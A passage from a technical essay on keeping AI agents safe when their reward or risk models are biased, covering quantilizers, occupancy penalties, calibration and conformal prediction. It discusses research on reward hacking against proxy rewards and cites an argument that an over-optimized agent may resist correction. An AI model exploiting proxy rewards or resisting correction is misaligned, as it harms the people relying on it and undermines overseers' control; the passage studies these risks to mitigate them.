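| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
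| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Most of the improvement on glucose came from comparing occupancy, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9. For the language model, where the two comparisons are equivalent, χ²'s advantage over KL was smaller than the variation in KL results between training runs. The evidence is therefore stronger for occupancy measures than for χ². Laidlaw and colleagues also chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which developers normally can't do.

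Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation *r*:

*r* × (measured gain) − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − (measured gain)²).

In the example above, this guarantees a true gain of 0.56 instead of 0.5. Both formulas become positive at the same measured gain, 1.2, so the newer one doesn't certify any additional policies as improvements. But it gives training a more accurate target, and policies trained on it had better worst-case rewards in the tests.

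Liu and colleagues also found a practical flaw in the earlier method, which estimates π/π₀ with a neural network. The network had too little training to detect some behavior that the reference policy never shows, so the trained policies still visited places where the guarantee doesn't apply. Training the network for longer reduced these visits.

Both methods still require knowing *r*. Liu and colleagues chose the value of *r* whose policy had the best worst-case reward, and their choices ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. A correlation measured in the wrong environment can also mislead. For the agent with dry-weather records, *r* is close to 1 at the dry site, so the formula gives almost no penalty, but *r* may be much lower where the agent will work.

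### Objections to relying on trusted behavior

The trusted distribution may itself be unsafe, or may become unsafe when an agent copies it. For example, an agent that copies the weather-checking operators but doesn't check the weather will cause disasters far more often than they did. Before allowing any optimization, developers can let the agent imitate the operators under supervision and measure the harm it causes. Even then, if they observe one disaster in 10,000 trial decisions, the true rate could be nearly five times as high at 95% confidence. With *q* = 1%, the bound would then be almost 5%.

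Risk also adds up over many decisions, as it did under the guardrail's fixed limit. To keep the chance of any disaster below 1% over 1,000 decisions with *q* = 1%, the trusted distribution would need a disaster rate of at most one in ten million. Developers would need about 30 million records without a disaster to show this with 95% confidence.

The bound gets weaker still if a disaster requires several steps. Suppose operators switch off each of three safeguards 1% of the time, and all three one time in a million. An agent that quantilizes separately at each step with *q* = 10% could switch off each safeguard 10% of the time, and all three one time in a thousand, because its bound grows by a factor of ten at each step.

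The agent could instead quantilize over whole plans, so that the factor of 1/*q* applies only once. But this allows little optimization at each step of a long plan. With *q* = 1% and ten steps, the total factor of 100 is equivalent to choosing from the top 63% of actions at each step. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions under the assumption that costs are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm for calculating the policy. The algorithm makes planning practical but doesn't make the trusted distribution safer.

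An agent with a modest goal might also hand the task to an unlimited optimizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely do this if people rarely do. If people do it once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% does it at most once in 10,000.

Limiting optimization also reduces the gains when the model is correct. In the first table, the maximizer would get 1.898 with a correct model, compared with 1.449 for the quantilizer with *q* = 1%. *When to use quantilization* argues that the method works best when some fairly common actions are much better than average, and that imitation is otherwise the better choice. A quantilizer also can't discover a treatment that no doctor in its trusted distribution would try.

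If the reward model is already cautious, staying close to the reference policy can needlessly limit performance. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that in language models, a KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model but made them worse with a pessimistic one. The best policy performed well despite being far from the reference. *iADD* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for image generators, where a KL penalty reduced reward exploitation but gave worse results than the paper's own method, which doesn't use one.

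Quantilizers also face a practical obstacle. In a reply to a comment on its newsletter, Forethought says that how to train one is an open problem.

### A general limit on optimization

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimization as a matter of principle. Their argument has four steps:

1. A trained model never fully achieves its training objective, because its size, its data and its training time are all limited.
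2. The objective is itself only an approximation of what the developers want.
3. Whether further optimization helps or harms depends on the tail of the gap between the two, compared with the tail of what the developers want. They can't measure either tail, because they can't write down exactly what they want.
4. Developers therefore can't tell in advance where optimization becomes harmful, so they should stop before they reach that point.

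Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model. They think this is urgent because a capable agent that has passed the breaking point may resist correction, which could make the damage irreversible.

Reddy and Karmakar's experiments are consistent with the claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, since true reward collapsed in the small problem but only leveled off in the larger one. The claim that severe failure is the plausible default is less secure, because it relies on theorems about particular families of distributions and on a judgment that the gap probably has the heavier tail. Maier and colleagues' proposed limits also increase some of the errors their argument starts from, since stopping early leaves the model further from its objective and a smaller model can represent less.

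A more practical difficulty is that developers can't leave a safety margin before a point they can't locate. They can still set a quantilizer's *q*, because that requires only the trusted distribution's disaster rate and the highest rate they will accept. If those are 0.01% and 0.1%, *q* must be at least 10%.

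## How can an agent find out that its risk estimates are biased?

An agent can compare the harm its model predicted with the harm that followed. It should do this for the actions it chose, since a model can be right on average over all actions and still be wrong about the ones the agent chose. The agent also needs enough outcomes to compare, which are hard to get when harm is rare, and they must come from conditions like those it will face.

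### Calibration on chosen actions

Suppose a risk model rates 10,000 novel actions. The agent gains roughly 2 from an action if all goes well and loses 100 in a disaster. It rejects the actions with a predicted risk of 5%, then takes the 1,000 with the highest estimated payoffs from the rest. Suppose we also know how the actions it didn't take would have turned out.

| Actions | Number | Predicted disasters | Observed disasters |
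|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 95 | 95 |
| Predicted risk of 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Predicted risk of 0.5% | 9,000 | 45 | 45 |
| Predicted risk of 0.5%, not chosen | 8,000 | 40 | 25 |
| Predicted risk of 0.5%, chosen | 1,000 | 5 | 20 |

The model is calibrated overall and at both levels of predicted risk. But 2% of the chosen actions end in disaster, four times the predicted rate and well above the break-even point of 0.98%. This can happen when a high payoff is a sign of danger that the model does not account for, as with the fast route through the loading bay.

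*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) explains that if a model is calibrated, trusting its forecasts is the best policy among those that use only the forecasts. The agent in the table also uses payoffs, so this result doesn't apply to it. The notes also distinguish calibration from accuracy. A model that gave all 10,000 actions the average risk of 0.95% would be calibrated, but an agent that trusted it would accept even the actions with a 5% risk, because 0.95% is just below the break-even point.

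A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between a predicted probability and the true frequency among cases with that prediction. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) criticizes this measure because tiny changes in the predictions can make it jump. Suppose half of a group of actions are harmless and half have a 1% risk. A model that predicts 0.5% for all of them has an error of zero. If the model predicts 0.4999% for the harmless actions and 0.5001% for the others, the error jumps to about half a percentage point, although the agent would make the same decisions. The paper judges miscalibration by its effect on decisions and requires a measure that developers can estimate from a small sample.

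Bias is hard to detect from a small sample when harm is rare. If the model predicts five disasters among 1,000 chosen actions and twenty occur, that is strong evidence that the prediction was too low. With only 100 chosen actions, the same rates would give two disasters where the model predicted 0.5, but two or more would occur about 9% of the time even if the model were unbiased.

### A margin from past errors

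Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others introduced in the late 1990s, uses a model's past errors to put a margin around its next prediction. A simple version for costs has four steps:

1. Set aside 99 past cases that the model didn't train on.
2. For each case, calculate how much the actual cost exceeded the predicted one.
3. Sort these errors and take the 95th smallest as the margin.
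4. Add the margin to the predicted cost of the next action to get an upper limit.

The method assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new case's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being within the margin. This holds for any model, though a bad model will have a wide margin.

The cases outside the margin may be the ones that matter most. If 2% of cases are disasters with a loss of 100, a 95% limit can leave all of them out. The guarantee is also an average over all decisions. It allows about 50 misses in 1,000 decisions, and if the agent takes the novel action in 100 of them, all 50 misses could be among those 100.

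An agent breaks the exchangeability assumption when it uses its model to choose actions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage, or how often the limits contain the truth, can be far lower for selected cases than for cases in general.

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in protein design. An engineer trains a model on measured proteins, then uses it to propose a new protein that should be better than any of them. The paper calls this situation feedback covariate shift, meaning that the training data influence which proteins come next, but the relationship between a protein and its quality stays the same.

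Their correction weights each past case by

(probability of the case under the new way of choosing) / (its probability in the old data).

Suppose an agent has calibration records for 90 routine actions and 10 novel ones, but will now choose novel actions 90% of the time. Each novel record gets a weight of 9 and each routine record 0.11, so the ten novel records have 90% of the total weight. The next novel action also has a weight of 9, which is 8.3% of the new total of 109. Its error is unknown and could be the largest of all, so no finite margin guarantees 95% coverage, although a finite margin for 90% coverage is still possible.

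Fannjiang and colleagues also account for how the engineer's choice would have differed with slightly different training data. They tested the method on 8,192 fluorescent proteins whose brightness was already known, training on 96 to 384 of them at a time. With a 90% target, coverage was at most 92.4%. The intervals widened as the search favored higher predictions more strongly, and in the hardest settings many covered the whole range of possible values. In a second test, on virus proteins used in gene therapy, more than 17% of the designs had infinite intervals when the search favored high predictions most strongly.

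Developers can use wide intervals to decide when to stop optimizing. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising as the search got stronger. But beyond a certain strength, designs became less likely to have an interval entirely above the brightness of a natural protein.

Another correction is to calibrate only on past cases that are still exchangeable with the new case after selection. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops this idea for selection rules that depend on the data, with the goal of achieving the stated coverage among the selected cases.

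When an agent repeatedly updates its control policy, a margin calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next, because the new policy leads to different situations. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses this by adding an allowance for the change, which requires a known limit on how much a policy change can affect the errors.

Developers may also want to use the margins to choose the policy. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conformal Policy Control* that picking the most ambitious policy that looks safe leads to the optimizer's curse. Their method starts with a policy known to be safe and limits how many times more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one. It raises this limit gradually and stops before the estimated risk, with a safety adjustment, exceeds what the user will tolerate.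 This resembles a quantilizer whose *q* is chosen using data on harm. In one of their tests, which involved designing biological molecules, moderate risk control improved the results because the agent wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. The method's guarantee covers average loss and assumes that the environment doesn't change.

### Choosing an action from a prediction set

For outcomes that fall into categories, conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a margin. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, ask how a risk-averse agent should use such sets. In their criterion, the agent picks an action and a certificate, which is a utility level it expects to reach. It maximizes the average certificate, subject to

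P(utility ≥ certificate) ≥ 1 − α.

This is a form of value at risk. The best policy is provably to build a suitable prediction set, then pick the action with the best worst case within it. If the agent knows only that the sets have the stated coverage, this rule is also the best choice against the least favorable distribution when α is below 0.5.

One of their experiments used chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four actions. The table uses their utilities for two of the diagnoses.

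| | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Worst case | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Average if 80% likely healthy | 8.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

If the prediction set contains both diagnoses, the rule selects more testing, with a certificate of 4. An agent that maximizes expected utility does nothing if it estimates an 80% chance that the patient is healthy.

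An agent that trusted calibrated forecasts had the highest average utility but took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), a method from Kiyani and colleagues, reduced that share to below 10% at α = 0.02, while average utility fell by less than 5%. In a movie recommendation task, RAC with α = 0.05 cut recommendations of movies that users rated 1 or 2 by 75% and lowered average utility by 15%.

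Like value at risk in general, the criterion ignores disasters with a probability below α. The developers would need to set α below 2% to make the agent refuse the novel action when it correctly estimates a 2% risk.

RAC's guarantee also holds only on average over all actions. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) require it to hold separately for each action the agent takes. This is difficult because the prediction sets determine the actions, which in turn determine which cases each guarantee must cover. Their method, AC-RAC, gives each action its own threshold and adjusts all the thresholds together. It requires exchangeable data and a finite list of actions.

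On the X-rays, AC-RAC was the only method tested that met the 5% error limit for every action. It also made fewer critical errors than RAC, though its certificates were slightly lower. AC-RAC chose quarantine for 2.7% of patients, while RAC never chose it. AC-RAC's prediction sets contained an average of 3.37 of the four possible diagnoses, slightly more than RAC's 3.25, so both methods ruled out less than one diagnosis on average.

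### When can an agent take a forecast at face value?

Full calibration requires the forecast to be right on average at every value it can take. With many possible outcomes, verifying this needs an impractical amount of data. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, therefore study forecasts that have passed only some tests. Each test uses a function *h* of the forecast *f* and checks that

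E[*h*(*f*) × (outcome − *f*)] = 0.

The agent considers every relationship between forecasts and outcomes that would pass the tests the forecast has passed, and picks the policy whose average utility is highest in the worst case. It ignores the forecast if there are no tests, and trusts it completely if the forecast passes every possible test.

Suppose half the forecasts for the novel action are 0.1% and half are 1.5%, and the only test shows that the average risk is 0.8%, as forecast. An agent that trusts the forecasts takes the novel action at 0.1% and the routine action at 1.5%, which is worth 1.449 on average if the forecasts are right. But the true risks could be 1.6% where the forecast is 0.1% and 0% where it is 1.5%. The forecasts would still pass the test, but the policy would be worth only 0.684. Always taking the novel action is worth 1.184 in both cases, so the robust policy is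 to ignore the difference between the forecasts and take the novel action even when its forecast risk is 1.5%.

A second test, decision calibration, could justify trusting the difference between the 0.1% and 1.5% forecasts. It requires forecasts to be right on average within each group of cases for which the same action looks best, so the developers would check the two sets of forecasts separately. Kiyani and colleagues prove that once a forecast passes these tests, taking it at face value is the policy with the best worst-case result, and further tests don't change this.

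Decision calibration is a weaker, more practical version of the calibration that Demski wanted to require directly. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) introduced it and showed that the data needed depends on the number of actions rather than the number of different forecasts the model can make. The model in the first table fails a decision calibration test when the developers check the chosen actions as a separate group.

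If nobody has checked decision calibration, the agent can sometimes use weaker properties that come from training. For example, common regression models trained to minimize squared error have errors uncorrelated with their predictions. Kiyani and colleagues used this property to build a robust policy for choosing capacity for a bike-sharing service and investment levels for houses. On ordinary test data, the robust policy had 2% and 4% lower utility than a policy that trusted the forecasts. On data altered to hurt an agent that trusts the forecasts, its utility was 5% and 7% higher. The altered data still satisfied the known property, so the agent couldn't have detected the change by checking that property.

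### How many harmless trials are enough?

If an action has caused no harm in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its risk is about 3/*n*. An action with risk *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of causing no harm in *n* trials, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have more than 30 cases. For example, a surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can't rule out a risk of about 3%.

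To show that the novel action's risk is below the break-even point of 1/102, the agent needs about 3 × 102 = 306 harmless trials. If the true risk is 2%, there is a 99.8% chance of at least one disaster in 306 trials, so the trials would reveal the bias by causing the harm the agent wants to avoid. Even if the true risk is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance of a disaster. After one disaster, the agent would need about 484 trials in total to show that the risk is below 1/102. Such trials may be reasonable if a disaster means a broken package, but not if it kills someone or destroys the agent.

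The trials must also be independent. In the weather example, the novel action is never dangerous on dry days, and one day in five is wet. If all 306 trials take place on one day, there is an 80% chance that the day is dry and the action passes, even though its overall risk is 2%.

Testing many actions brings back the selection problem. An action with a risk of 1.5% has a 1% chance of passing all 306 trials, but if thirty such actions are tested, there is a 26% chance that at least one passes. Running about 650 trials per action would reduce that chance to 0.2%.

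*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three becomes too pessimistic when analysts combine several probabilities. Suppose an agent watches for ten kinds of accident and sees none in 300 trials. The upper limit on the probability of each kind is 1%, so adding them gives 10%. But no accident of any kind happened, so the upper limit for all ten together is still 1%.

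Other evidence can replace some of the dangerous trials:

- Near misses are more common than disasters. If there are ten near misses for every disaster, about 31 trials without a near miss are enough to put the risk of disaster below 1/102. But if the true ratio is two to one, the same trials only show that the risk is below about 5%.
- Simulation can cover conditions that are rare or dangerous in reality. The agent could measure how often it rains at its workplace without taking any risk, then simulate the novel action on wet floors. However, a million simulated trials can't reveal a hazard that the simulator leaves out.
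- Small-scale tests reduce the cost of an accident, for example by using foam obstacles instead of forklifts. They give the right probability only if the change doesn't affect it. Testing a delivery robot at low speed would miss the risks that grow quickly with speed.

### What to do about a detected bias

The simplest response is to correct the estimate. In the first table, the agent could raise its risk estimate for actions like the chosen ones from 0.5% to 2%. It would then refuse those actions and might turn to others with slightly lower payoffs, whose risk estimates nobody has tested separately. The developers therefore have to repeat the check after each correction.

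If the evidence shows a bias but not its exact size, the agent can widen its model set. Twenty disasters among 1,000 chosen actions are compatible with a risk of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. That whole range is above the break-even point, so the agent can refuse such actions without knowing the exact risk. One disaster in 50 trials is compatible with a risk of 0.05% to about 11%. The novel action is better than the routine at some of these values and worse at others, so this is a good case for asking a mentor.

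### Biases that the available data can't reveal

No test can detect a bias that the test data shares with the training data. A model trained on the dry-weather records will look calibrated on held-back records from the same place, and conformal margins will have the right coverage there. The correction from Fannjiang and colleagues doesn't help if the records omit the weather, because the relationship between the recorded action and its outcome changes at the new site.

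Held-out records will also be missing any disasters that destroyed the log, and if a lenient judge labeled both the training and the test cases, its mistakes will appear in both.

The developers also can't use the records to find false alarms about actions that the agent always refuses. To find errors like these, they need outside evidence, such as weather reports from the new site, repair bills for destroyed robots, or the results a mentor got by taking an action that the agent refused.
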